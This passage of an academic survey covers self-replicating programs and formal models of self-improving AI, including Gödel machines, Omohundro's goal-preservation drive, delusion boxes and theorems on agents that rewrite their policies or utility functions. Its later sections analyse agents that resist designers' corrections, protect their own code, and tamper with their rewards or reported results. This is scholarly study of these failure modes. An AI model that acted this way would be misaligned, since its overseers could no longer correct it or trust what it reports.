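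Avida, a system inspired by Tierra, shows that selection can make self-copying programs more complex when something rewards complexity. Its programs earn extra processor time by completing calculations that the experimenters specify, and according to Standish, their complexity increased over time under these rewards. But *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* notes a common criticism, that Avida's programs do not interact directly and that evolution would stagnate without the added tasks. Standish considers neither Tierra nor Avida open-ended, because both seem to use up the possibilities of a simple environment.

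### Evolving loops

In 1999, Hiroki Sayama made Langton's loops evolve. Langton's dead loops block the space they occupy, so Sayama first designed loops that dissolve. He then designed evoloops, whose instructions can change when loops collide. The rule is deterministic, so all the variation comes from interactions between loops. Sayama and Nehaniv call this the first Darwinian evolution of self-reproducing patterns in a cellular automaton. But small loops need less time and space to reproduce, so evolution tends to make the loops smaller and simpler, as it did with programs in Tierra when short ones had the advantage.

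### Self-copying programs from random ones

Tierra, Avida and the evoloops all started with a designed replicator. A few experimenters instead found self-copying programs by random search, including John Koza with Lisp programs and Andrew Pargellis with a system called Amoeba. Later, in *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random programs and let them rewrite one another.

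Their main system, BFF, extends a minimal programming language called Brainfuck. Each program is a string of 64 bytes, and only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The instructions move two heads along the string, copy a byte from one head to the other, add or subtract 1, and repeat a loop. A population, or "soup", contains 131,072 (2¹⁷) programs. In each round, or epoch, the system joins programs in random pairs to make strings of 128 bytes, runs each string for a limited number of steps, and splits it back into two programs. Because instructions and data share the same string, either program can overwrite itself or its partner. The system doesn't score programs, and it never adds or removes any.

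To detect a takeover, the researchers compared how varied the individual bytes were with how well the whole soup could be compressed. Random bytes hardly compress, whereas a soup full of copies of one program compresses very well. In 40% of 1,000 runs, a sudden takeover occurred within 16,000 epochs. One replicator they analysed uses an eight-instruction loop to copy one byte at a time into the other half of the string, in reverse order. The replicator reads the same in both directions, so the reversed copy also works.

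They ran several controls, most of them 1,000 times, to find out where the replicators came from:

| Conditions | Runs with a transition |
|---|---|
| 16,000 epochs, with random mutation | 40% |
| 16,000 epochs, without mutation | about the same |
| 16,000 epochs, without mutation and with a fixed sequence of pairings | about 50% |
| 128 epochs | 3 of 1,000 |
| 128 epochs, with one hand-written replicator added | 22% |

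The short runs suggest that few soups contain a successful replicator at the start. In the runs with an added replicator, 128 epochs were often long enough for a takeover, although most single replicators were destroyed before they could spread. Replicators also arose in the runs without mutation, so random changes from outside are not necessary for them to appear. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

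Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, qualified this conclusion. The group, which includes two members of the 2024 team, built a detector that can recognise a single replicator before it takes over. It runs a program against random bytes for five generations in several separate trials and checks how many of the 64 bytes are preserved. This made it possible to compare the soup with methods in which programs never meet:

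| Method | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| new programs of uniformly random bytes | 29 million |
| new programs with bytes in the proportions the soup writes just before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| new programs in which half of the bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| the same, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

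The best random method needed to test only about one-fiftieth as many programs as the soup did to find a replicator. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful search method. When they prevented the soup from combining longer and longer copied pieces, replicators still appeared but no longer took over, so interaction matters for spreading a replicator rather than finding one.

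The correction is fair, but the comparison depends on how much help the random method gets. The value 64 is useful because it is the distance from any byte to the same position in the neighbouring program, and an experimenter had to know that. Knierim and colleagues also tried mutating existing programs at roughly the rate at which the soup changes them. With uniformly random bytes, they needed to test between 200 million and 950 million programs, 40 to 190 times as many as in the soup. With bytes drawn in the soup's own proportions, they still needed two to seven times as many as in the soup. The soup is therefore a much better search than blind mutation, but a simple hint about which bytes matter improves a search more than all the soup's interactions do.

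### Whether this lowers the complexity threshold

Von Neumann guessed that a self-reproducing machine needs millions of parts, whereas a replicator in BFF needs only a few instructions. About one in 29 million random BFF programs copies itself, so the chance of picking one at random is only slightly lower than that of guessing three bytes correctly. But the parts being counted are very different. BFF already has an instruction that copies a byte, and its interpreter reads the program, carries out each instruction and restarts the procedure with a new partner. In Taylor's terms, the interpreter supplies A and C, and the program supplies only B.

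*Computational Life* shows that the emergence of replicators depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte is a replicator, because it is an instruction that copies itself to the start of the neighbouring program. Almost every run had a transition within 1,000 epochs. Replicators never appeared in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and may then jump. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant in which 25 bytes are enough, but still found no replicators after billions of executions. If all 25 bytes had to be right, a random string would match them about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. Replicators added by hand often took over quickly in both versions, so the difficulty lies in finding the first one.

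*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts systems of this kind with von Neumann's and Langton's automata, where the rule is comparatively simple and the replicator contains its own constructor. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares BFF with Barricelli's integers. Both produce replicators that nobody designed, but BFF relies on a fixed interpreter, whereas Barricelli's norms define the rules of interaction.

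*Computational Life* therefore doesn't lower the threshold for a machine that has to build its own constructor. But it does bear on how the first reproducer arises, a question von Neumann set aside. Self-copying can begin without a designer or a fitness function when the environment already supplies most of what copying requires. Marletto and Taylor both expect evolution to start from such crude copiers and to produce accurate machinery later.

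The evidence for that later development is thin. In one experiment, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used programs for the Z80, a real processor. Replicators that copied themselves a few bytes at a time spread across the grid first. Others that used the processor's instruction for copying whole blocks of memory then displaced them. These later replicators copied more effectively, but by relying more on the processor.

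## The Gödel machine and provable self-improvement, 1965–2007

A separate line of work, which began in 1965, concerns machines that design their own improvements. Its main questions are whether a machine can rewrite the program it is running, and whether it can establish beforehand that the new program is better. Von Neumann had asked whether a machine can build another as complicated as itself. The programs in Tierra and BFF did not assess changes before making them.

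### Good's argument and seed AI

In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its best-known argument takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
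4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). He thought someone would probably build one within the twentieth century. In an earlier version of the idea, Good (1962) proposed teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Like von Neumann's machine, it would work from a description of itself, but it would revise the description instead of copying it.

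If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it would be better at design than they are, so it could design a machine better than itself. This does not imply an intelligence explosion, because the improvements could shrink. If each machine improved on its predecessor by half as much as the previous one had, the total improvement would never reach twice the first step. J. S. Hall pointed out that even if people can build an AI equal to themselves, and that AI can build another, neither is necessarily capable of unlimited self-improvement.

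Good did not explain how a machine would redesign itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, wrote on a mailing list in November 1999 that he had invented the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Such an AI would use each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or could develop nanotechnology.

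Yudkowsky later distinguished two kinds of self-improvement in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). In the weak kind, the improver stays the same while the stock it works on grows, as with human brains and human culture. In the strong kind, the improvements also make the improver better. An optimizing compiler, which translates programs into faster versions, can speed itself up by compiling its own source code. This is not the strong kind, because the compiler still makes the same changes to any program, so compiling itself again gains nothing. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do most of the work on an early seed AI, and admitted that nobody knew at what point self-improvement could continue without them.

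Neither Good nor Yudkowsky proved anything about self-improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published a formal design for a self-improving machine in *Gödel Machines* (2003), which he revised until 2006. Versions of his paper and Yudkowsky's appeared in the same book in 2007.

### The parts of a Gödel machine

A Gödel machine is a computer that rewrites its own program when it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel's self-referential formulas. The machine runs once, for *T* steps. Its state *s* is everything in its memory, including a clock, the latest input, the latest output and the program *p*. The initial program has two parts that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and the other searches for proofs.

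The goal is a utility function *u*. A typical one is the total reward *r* that the machine can expect from the present step *t* until the end of its life, given its state and that of its environment, *Env*:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[ *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

The program also contains axioms from which the proofs start:

| Axioms | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | how each step changes the memory | the instruction counter rises by 1 unless there is a jump |
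| Rewards and costs | the value of inputs and the cost of actions | total reward rises by 3 when two particular input bits are both 1 |
| Environment | how inputs can depend on outputs | the environment is an unknown but deterministic program |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, probability and strings | the rules for expected values |
| Initial state | the memory at step 1, including the program | bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
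| Utility | the goal | the formula above |

The searcher tries out proof techniques, which are short programs that write proofs. A technique can extend a proof only through fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier theorems, so every proof is valid. Another instruction turns the current contents of part of the memory into a theorem, so proofs can use inputs the machine has received and the results of programs it has run. This instruction must reject any part of the memory that would change during the reading, such as a pointer that the reading routine uses. Von Neumann had avoided the same difficulty by putting the description on a passive tape.

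The searcher divides its time among the techniques using universal search, a method Leonid Levin devised. Each technique *w* has a probability *P*(*w*), which is *K*⁻ˡ if the technique has length *l* and the language has *K* instructions. In phase *i*, the searcher runs every technique with a probability of at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ*P*(*w*) steps. A technique *w* that needs *f* steps will therefore finish before the searcher has spent about 4*f*/*P*(*w*) steps in all.

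Schmidhuber calls this search optimal up to a constant factor, because 1/*P*(*w*) does not depend on how hard the problem is. But the constant can be enormous. With 32 instructions to choose from, a technique ten instructions long has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵. If it needs 1,000 steps, the search may take 4.5 × 10¹⁸ steps, or about 140 years at a billion steps per second.

### The target theorem

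A proof technique can also propose a new program, called *switchprog*. The machine runs it only after proving a target theorem, which has the form

*u*[ *s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 1), *Env*(*t*₁) ] > *u*[ *s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 0), *Env*(*t*₁) ]

The switchbit is a bit in memory, set to 1 for "switch" and 0 for "carry on", and the sign ⊕ means "with this bit set as follows". According to the theorem, at time *t*₁ the machine can expect more utility from handing control to *switchprog* than from continuing to run *p*, which would keep looking for other rewrites.

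The time *t*₁ lies slightly in the future because checking takes time. When a proof ends in a target theorem, a routine checks whether *t*₁ is still far enough ahead. If so, it sets the bit to 1, waits until *t*₁ has passed and starts *switchprog*. That program may rewrite anything except parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. It may even delete the proof searcher.

### Axioms about the machine itself

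The axioms about the initial state seem to bring back the regress of plans within plans. A statement such as "bits 7 to 9 were 010" takes more than three bits to store, so a program that stored such a statement for every part of itself would have to be longer than itself.

The program avoids this by generating its axioms instead of storing them. When a proof technique needs axiom number *n*, a short routine works out the statement and writes it into the proof. The routine can also generate statements about its own bits, just as a quine prints its own code. Schmidhuber dismisses the charge of circularity with this observation alone. Zhang and colleagues later built a self-improving program directly from the recursion theorem and proved it equivalent, in a defined sense, to a Gödel machine.

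The hardware axioms specify what each instruction does to the memory. The machine needs them as well as its own text to prove facts about its own behaviour, including the behaviour of its proof searcher.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that if the axioms are consistent, then whenever the Gödel machine switches to a new program, starting that program has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. The theorem addresses the worry that accepting the first provable improvement, even a small one, might prevent a larger one later.

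In the one-paragraph proof, the machine has only two options, switching now or continuing to search. The value of continuing already includes the reward from whatever the searcher would find later. If waiting for a better program were worthwhile, the target theorem for the program already found would be false, and the machine could not prove it.

That last step requires axioms that are true of the machine and its environment, not just consistent. Consistent axioms can still be false. For example, one might state that the environment rewards something it does not reward. The theorem also adds little to the target theorem, which makes the same comparison. The important idea is to compare a rewrite with continued search, not just with the old program's performance.

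In the theorem, the new program is therefore "optimal" only compared with what the present searcher would find in the time left, not with every possible program, so a machine with a slow searcher may be right to accept a mediocre rewrite.

The result also depends on the utility function. If the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software. Schmidhuber argues that the machine could not adopt a "bogus" utility function with easy rewards, because it would first have to prove that the change was useful according to its current one.

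### A rewrite that saves steps

Suppose a machine has 1,000,000 steps left and earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer to a known kind of question. Its present routine takes 100 steps per answer. The searcher proposes a routine that takes 50 steps per answer, and installing it takes 200 steps. Assume for now that the search runs on a second processor, so it takes no time away from answering questions. If the searcher finds no other rewrite, the machine will give 10,000 answers with the old routine or 999,800/50 = 19,996 with the new one.

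To prove the target theorem, the machine must show that the new routine answers every possible question correctly in at most 50 steps, that installing it damages nothing else, and that questions will keep arriving and correct answers will keep earning reward. It must also show that waiting would not be better. Suppose reading a question takes 10 steps, so no routine can answer in fewer. Installing the new routine pauses the search for 200 steps, which delays any later rewrite and loses at most 20 answers. The new routine gains one answer every 100 steps, so switching is better if the searcher will find nothing else for more than 2,000 steps. The machine may be able to prove this without predicting the search, for example if any further proof would take more than 2,000 steps to write out. But if the searcher would find a 10-step routine within the next 100 steps, the target theorem is false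 and the machine should wait.

Schmidhuber makes the same point with a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The machine only has to prove whether its utility is higher with or without the rewrite. It does not have to calculate either value.

Now let one processor do everything, so that the machine answers no questions while it searches. If finding the proof takes *C* steps, the total number of answers is

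(1,000,000 − *C* − 200) / 50

which exceeds 10,000 only if *C* is less than 499,800. Suppose the proof takes 600,000 steps. With 400,000 steps left, the old routine would give 4,000 more answers and the new one gives 7,996, so the machine is right to switch. Yet it would have given 10,000 answers if it had never searched. The target theorem cannot prevent this loss, because it compares only what happens after *t*₁, when the machine has already paid for the proof.

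With 32 instructions, universal search is guaranteed to complete only techniques of two or three instructions within 499,800 steps. A designer can improve the odds by adding useful theorems to the axioms, so that the machine doesn't have to prove them. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems to add. He also describes cases where a short proof is enough. For example, a machine may begin with a general method that needs very long preparation, in a world where pressing a lever brings a reward. Simple axioms then allow a short proof that the machine should stop preparing and press the lever.

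### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some real improvements may be unprovable from the machine's axioms. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will ignore them, even with unlimited time, and replies that people cannot do much about such cases either. His reply overlooks that people often adopt a change after a successful trial, without proving anything. A Gödel machine can also run experiments and learn from them, but it can rewrite itself based on the results only if it can prove from its axioms that the rewrite has higher expected utility.

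Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, showed that any automatic test of improvements must have a weakness of this kind. They consider a gate, a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed replacement for the current program. As in Cohen's proof about detecting self-copying programs, a proposal can run the gate on its own code and then make the verdict wrong by performing badly if accepted and well if rejected. The paper also extends the result to gates that use randomness and are wrong at most a third of the time, and to searchers that need to find only one improvement in a source that contains some. A Gödel machine with true axioms never accepts a bad rewrite, but it misses good ones as a result.

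Schmidhuber considers such undecidability results mostly irrelevant in practice, since they concern infinitely many cases and a typical machine handles a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. Moser and colleagues confirm that a gate can judge proposals correctly if the list is finite and it scores each one over a fixed number of steps. But they also construct a series of updates in which the fixed-step score rises every time while the true score falls.

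The amount of computation needed for proof search has been the greater obstacle. Schmidhuber points out that important proofs, such as that of the four-colour theorem, already rely heavily on computers, and that hard proofs are hard for people too. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he acknowledged that no practical Gödel machine existed yet, and *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) reported that there was still none. Later designers mostly replaced proof with testing. For example, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires statistical evidence that a change is an improvement.

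### Whether the axioms and the proofs can be trusted

A valid proof from false axioms can lead the machine to make a harmful rewrite. If the questions in the example stop arriving after 100 steps, contrary to the axioms, the machine spends 200 steps installing a routine it will never use.

Schmidhuber replies that the axioms need not describe the environment exactly, because they can specify a set of possible environments, even all computable ones, and use probability theory for the rest. Weaker assumptions are more likely to be true, but less can be proved from them. The set of all computable environments includes one that stops giving reward as soon as the machine rewrites itself, so no rewrite is better in every environment. The designer therefore has to weight some environments more than others, and the proofs depend on those weights.

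The hardware axioms can be false too, because real computers make errors. Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine should treat its theorems, including those about itself, as true only with some probability.

The machine must also rely on its own proof system. Before it switches, it checks that the proof ends in a target theorem, but it does not prove that its axioms are consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that it could do so only if they were inconsistent. The designer has built in the assumption that whatever the machine proves is safe to act on.

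This is enough for a small rewrite like the faster routine. The same proof searcher continues whether or not the machine switches, so the machine can compare the two futures without proving that every later rewrite will be good. Schmidhuber also expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. In his example, a machine has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and half an hour before the shops close. It can first prove that it should leave immediately, then work out the route.

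A rewrite that replaces the proof searcher is harder to justify, because the machine has to predict what a different searcher will do. When asked what prevents later rewrites from being destructive, as he often was, Schmidhuber answered that a proof of the target theorem already covers every later rewrite that the present one leads to. This is correct, but it makes the theorem much harder to prove, a task *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* calls "extremely hard indeed". If the new searcher uses the same axioms, the machine can't justify the replacement just by arguing that later rewrites will be good because they will have been proved good. That argument requires a proof that whatever the axioms prove is true, which Löb's theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains.

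## Whether a rational agent would change itself, from 2008

A Gödel machine can rewrite its own goals, but only after proving that the change is good by its present goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to treat their goals in much the same way. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless a designer explicitly counteracts them. His argument for a drive to preserve goals runs roughly as follows:

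1. A system chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goals best.
2. Changing its goals is also an action. Its main effect is that a system with different goals will act from then on.
3. That system will usually do less for the present goals than an unchanged one would.
4. The present system will therefore usually refuse the change.

The argument applies only to the system's goals. Omohundro expected such systems to improve themselves in other ways, since a more capable system is better at achieving its goals, whatever they are. He also expected them to clarify their goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), the text of his talk, gives the example of a chess player that should also play checkers and must decide how much each game matters. A utility function settles this by assigning a number to every outcome.

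A rational agent sometimes has reason to change its goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the example of an agent that may want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with it. The agent still judges the change by its present goals, and in this case the change serves them.

Von Neumann and Kleene asked how a machine can build or describe another like itself. The models that formalise Omohundro's argument assume that an agent can rewrite itself, and the question is whether it would choose to.

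### The simpleton gambit and the delusion box

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring based their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows how an agent with no limits on its reasoning would act. In Hutter's model, the agent is separate from its environment, which has no access to the agent's code.

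*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) let the environment read the agent's code and introduced an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. The agent can have more reward than it could get in any other way if it makes itself unable to do anything except some default action (LessWrong, *Simpleton Gambit*). If the offer is genuine, an agent that maximises reward accepts. If the agent is mistaken about the offer, it gives up its intelligence for very little. Omohundro's argument does not rule out accepting, because the agent keeps its goal and gives up only its abilities, which is a good trade by its present goal.

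In a companion paper, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, let the environment write the agent's code as well as read it. Their four agents all choose actions by the same rule. If *h* is the history of actions and observations so far, its value is

*v*(*h*) = *w* · *u*(*h*) + maxₐ Σₒ ρ(*o* | *ha*) *v*(*hao*)

Here *u*(*h*) is the utility of the history, *w* is the weight the agent gives to that moment, and ρ(*o* | *ha*) is the probability it assigns to observing *o* after taking action *a*. The agents differ in *u* and *w*.

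Ring and Orseau first gave each agent a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to alter its observations. They then also let the environment rewrite the agent.

| Agent | Source of utility | With the delusion box | If the environment can also rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward-seeking | the reward it observes | sets the reward to 1 for ever | protects its code and does little else |
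| goal-seeking | observations that show the goal achieved | feeds itself the shortest such observations | looks for a safe place to use the box, or pursues the real goal |
| prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next observation | feeds itself a predictable sequence | protects its code, but the box blinds it to threats |
| knowledge-seeking | ruling out possible environments | avoids constant use of the box | protects its code and goes on learning |

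The reward-seeking agent can choose to use the box without being certain that it exists. Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least *P*. Not using it gives at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is two thirds when *r* is 0.5.

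Once the environment can rewrite the agent, the reward-seeker can lose its reward. Ring and Orseau compared it with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In their special case, the environment can replace the code only with a simpleton that sets the box to give no reward. The reward-seeker then gets 1 at every step while its code is intact and 0 afterwards, so its utility function is the same as the survival agent's. A survival agent may permanently stop exploring. If it comes to believe that a certain action makes the environment delete its code for one step, it will never try that action again, and so will never find out whether the danger has passed.

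These results are weaker than theorems. Ring and Orseau called them "statements" supported by "arguments", and several depend on a particular pair of programs. The two concluded that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, since it alone behaves as its designers intended. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, considered that agent's utility function too specialised and wanted a remedy that also worked for agents with other purposes.

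### Hibbard's self-modifying policy

Hibbard proposed to calculate utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In his two small examples, such an agent does not use the delusion box, because false observations would make its model less accurate and reduce its utility. The agent might still rewrite its utility function into one that the box can satisfy, so Hibbard set out to prove that it would not.

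He defined a self-modifying policy as a function that takes a history and returns both an action and the policy to use next:

π(*h*) = (*a*, π′)

The value of a policy after history *h* is the utility now plus the discounted value of what follows, where γ is a number between 0 and 1:

*v*(π, *h*) = *u*(*h*) + γ *v*(π′, *ha*)

*v*(π, *ha*) = Σₒ ρ(*o* | *ha*) *v*(π, *hao*)

The optimal policy π\* always returns the action and next policy with the highest value. Hibbard's proposition is that π\* always returns itself as the next policy, assuming that the discount γ is constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

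The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history π\* prefers a different policy π′. Then π′ must have a strictly higher value than π\* after at least one possible observation. But Hibbard defined π\* to respond to any observation with the best available action and next policy, so no policy can have a higher value after that observation.

The calculation uses the same *u* at every step, so the agent gains nothing by adopting a utility function that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard concluded that the agent will not change its utility function or its discount. It can still learn, because the framework already updates the agent's predictions using its history. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he restated the result for agents with unlimited resources that stand outside their environment. He added that a designer may still build changes of the utility function into the agent's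 definition.

The proposition depends heavily on the third assumption, which makes the agent stay as it is if another policy has exactly the same value. The proposition therefore shows only that one optimal agent never modifies itself. Other optimal agents could break ties differently.

### Everitt and colleagues' three agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, wanted a result about every optimal agent. They modelled two kinds of self-modification:

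- **Policy modification.** Each action has two parts, (*a*, *p*). The first part affects the world, and *p* is the name of the policy that the agent will follow from the next step on.
- **Utility modification.** Each action is a pair (*a*, *u*′), where *u*′ is the agent's next utility function. The agent then follows a policy that is optimal for *u*′.

Policies need names for a reason that resembles the regress of plans within plans. A policy assigns an action to every history, so there are always more policies than actions, and the agent can't have a separate action for choosing each policy. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent choose among names, such as computer programs, and accepting that some policies have none. An interpreter turns each name into a working policy instantly, without error and without using any resources, in effect doing the job of the constructor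 that von Neumann had to design.

Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A learning program may act differently after each game, but the rule that maps its history to its actions stays the same.

The value of an action depends on which utility function judges the future and which policy the agent expects to follow. Let *h*′ be the history after the action and the next observation, and let *V*(π, *h*′) be the value of following policy π from there. The present policy and utility function are π and *u*, and the next ones are π′ and *u*′. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to define the value *Q*:

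| Agent | Value of an action |
|---|---|
| hedonistic | *Q* = E[ *u*′(*h*′) + γ *V*(π, *h*′) ] |
| ignorant | *Q* = E[ *u*(*h*′) + γ *V*(π, *h*′) ] |
| realistic | *Q* = E[ *u*(*h*′) + γ *V*(π′, *h*′) ] |

The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent judges by its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as though it could not change itself. The realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, but predicts what its modified self will actually do.

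### Two games of chess

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By entering a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The following numbers make the example simple enough to calculate.

Suppose the program plays two games. Its utility is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and γ is 0.9. If it tries, it wins with probability 0.8, and if it resigns, it loses. During the first game it can also install the new utility function, which takes effect at once and lasts through both games. A program with that function gets the same utility whether it wins or loses, so assume it resigns the second game.

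If the program tries in both games and changes nothing, all three agents give this the value 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52. The other values are:

| First game | Utility function | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| try | keep | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| try | replace | 1.90 | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| resign | keep | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| resign | replace | 1.90 | 0.72 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function, because both games then count as 1 whatever happens, for a total of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. It is also indifferent to whether it resigns the first game. The ignorant agent will try in the first game, but it is indifferent to the replacement because it assumes it will try in the second game either way. If it types the command, its true value falls from 1.52 to 0.8. The realistic agent foresees that it would resign the second game after the replacement, so it keeps its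 utility function.

The realistic agent's choice depends on what the modified program would do. If that program tried in half of its second games, the replacement would be worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.16, still less than 1.52. If it always tried, out of habit, the replacement and the original would both be worth 1.52, and the realistic agent might accept the change. This would do no harm by the original standard, because the program would play as before.

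The forum post *Universal agents and utility functions* describes another way to judge the future, in which an agent maximises the utility it will see in hindsight at the end of its life. In this example, that agent would also make the replacement.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Everitt and colleagues prove all three patterns in general. A hedonistic agent acts optimally if it always installs the utility function that returns 1, which gives it the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). An ignorant agent values a policy the same whether or not it includes a given self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident.

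Their main theorem concerns the realistic agent. Suppose its first policy π₁ is optimal by its first utility function *u*₁. Then, for every history *h* that the agent actually reaches and every later policy πₜ that it has installed by then,

*Q*₁(*h*, πₜ(*h*)) = *Q*₁(*h*, π₁(*h*))

where *Q*₁ is the realistic value calculated with *u*₁. The agent may change its policy any number of times, but each new policy does as well by the original goals as the first one would have done.

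The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy is optimal by *u*₁, and consider a next policy that would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so choosing that policy has a strictly lower value than choosing π₁. An optimal policy therefore never chooses it, so the next policy must be optimal too. This improves on Hibbard's result because it holds however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard's result was too weak to exclude the chess program's accident because it is also true of ignorant agents.

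The theorem supports Omohundro's argument and shows that it requires an agent to foresee the effects of changing itself and judge them by its current goals. Neither ability follows from intelligence alone, since the hedonistic agent in the example plans just as well as the realistic one.

The theorem also assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility functions depend on the modifications it makes. This excludes cases where an agent changes its goals so that others can trust it. Suppose a partner who can read the agent's code offers a deal worth 3 to any agent sure to keep a promise, and breaking the promise would bring an extra 1. An agent that would break the promise gets no deal, so the agent should, by its present goals, make itself value keeping the promise and collect the 3. Hibbard's condition that the environment cannot read the program rules out the same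 case.

Keeping the original goals is not always desirable either. Everitt and colleagues list three problems with realistic agents:

- If the designers made a mistake in *u*₁, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it.
- If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent will want to stop that learning.
- If the designers made it explore at random, it may remove the exploration because exploring lowers its expected utility.

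A realistic agent can still use a delusion box. In the chess example, it would not change its utility function, but it might change the program that reports the game's result.

### Agents that make mistakes

The theorem assumes that the agent's first policy is optimal, which no real system's is. The proof fails if the agent sometimes chooses badly, because it may then choose a bad successor.

Occasional mistakes can do much more harm when an agent can modify itself. Suppose an agent chooses badly in 1% of its steps and each mistake affects only that step. In 1,000 steps it acts well about 990 times. Now suppose each action also selects the next policy, and each mistake installs a useless policy that never repairs itself. The probability that the agent still has a good policy after *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ, or about 37% after 100 steps. Even if it runs forever, it acts well only 99 times on average.

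This is close to the worst case, since many mistakes would be minor or reversible, and an agent that knew its own error rate could protect its code from its own errors. But the example shows that a low error rate is not enough to replace the optimality that the theorem assumes. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows exactly which actions modify it. They say an important next step is to relax this assumption, so that the agent would have to learn what its modifications do.

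Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) dropped the separation between agent and environment altogether. It proposed a measure of intelligence for agents whose environment computes them, can modify them, and limits them in time and space.

### Whether the agent can still learn

An agent can keep its goals and still make itself worse at learning. A change that raises its utility on the evidence it has may remove the conditions it needs to learn from further evidence. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility-learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

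Their agent learns to sort examples into two classes, and can change the family of rules it chooses from. It makes a change whenever it can prove that the change will immediately raise its utility. A family is learnable in their sense if some number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a rule close to the best in the family, whatever the source of the examples. Statisticians have long known that a family is learnable exactly when its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way, is finite.

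Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that labels points on a line by whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. A polynomial of degree *d* can change sign up to *d* times, so it can match any labelling of *d* + 1 points. With ten examples, an agent that raises the degree to 9 can fit them all perfectly, even if someone chose the labels by tossing a coin. The perfect fit then gives no reason to trust the agent's next answer, although each increase in degree may have looked like an improvement.

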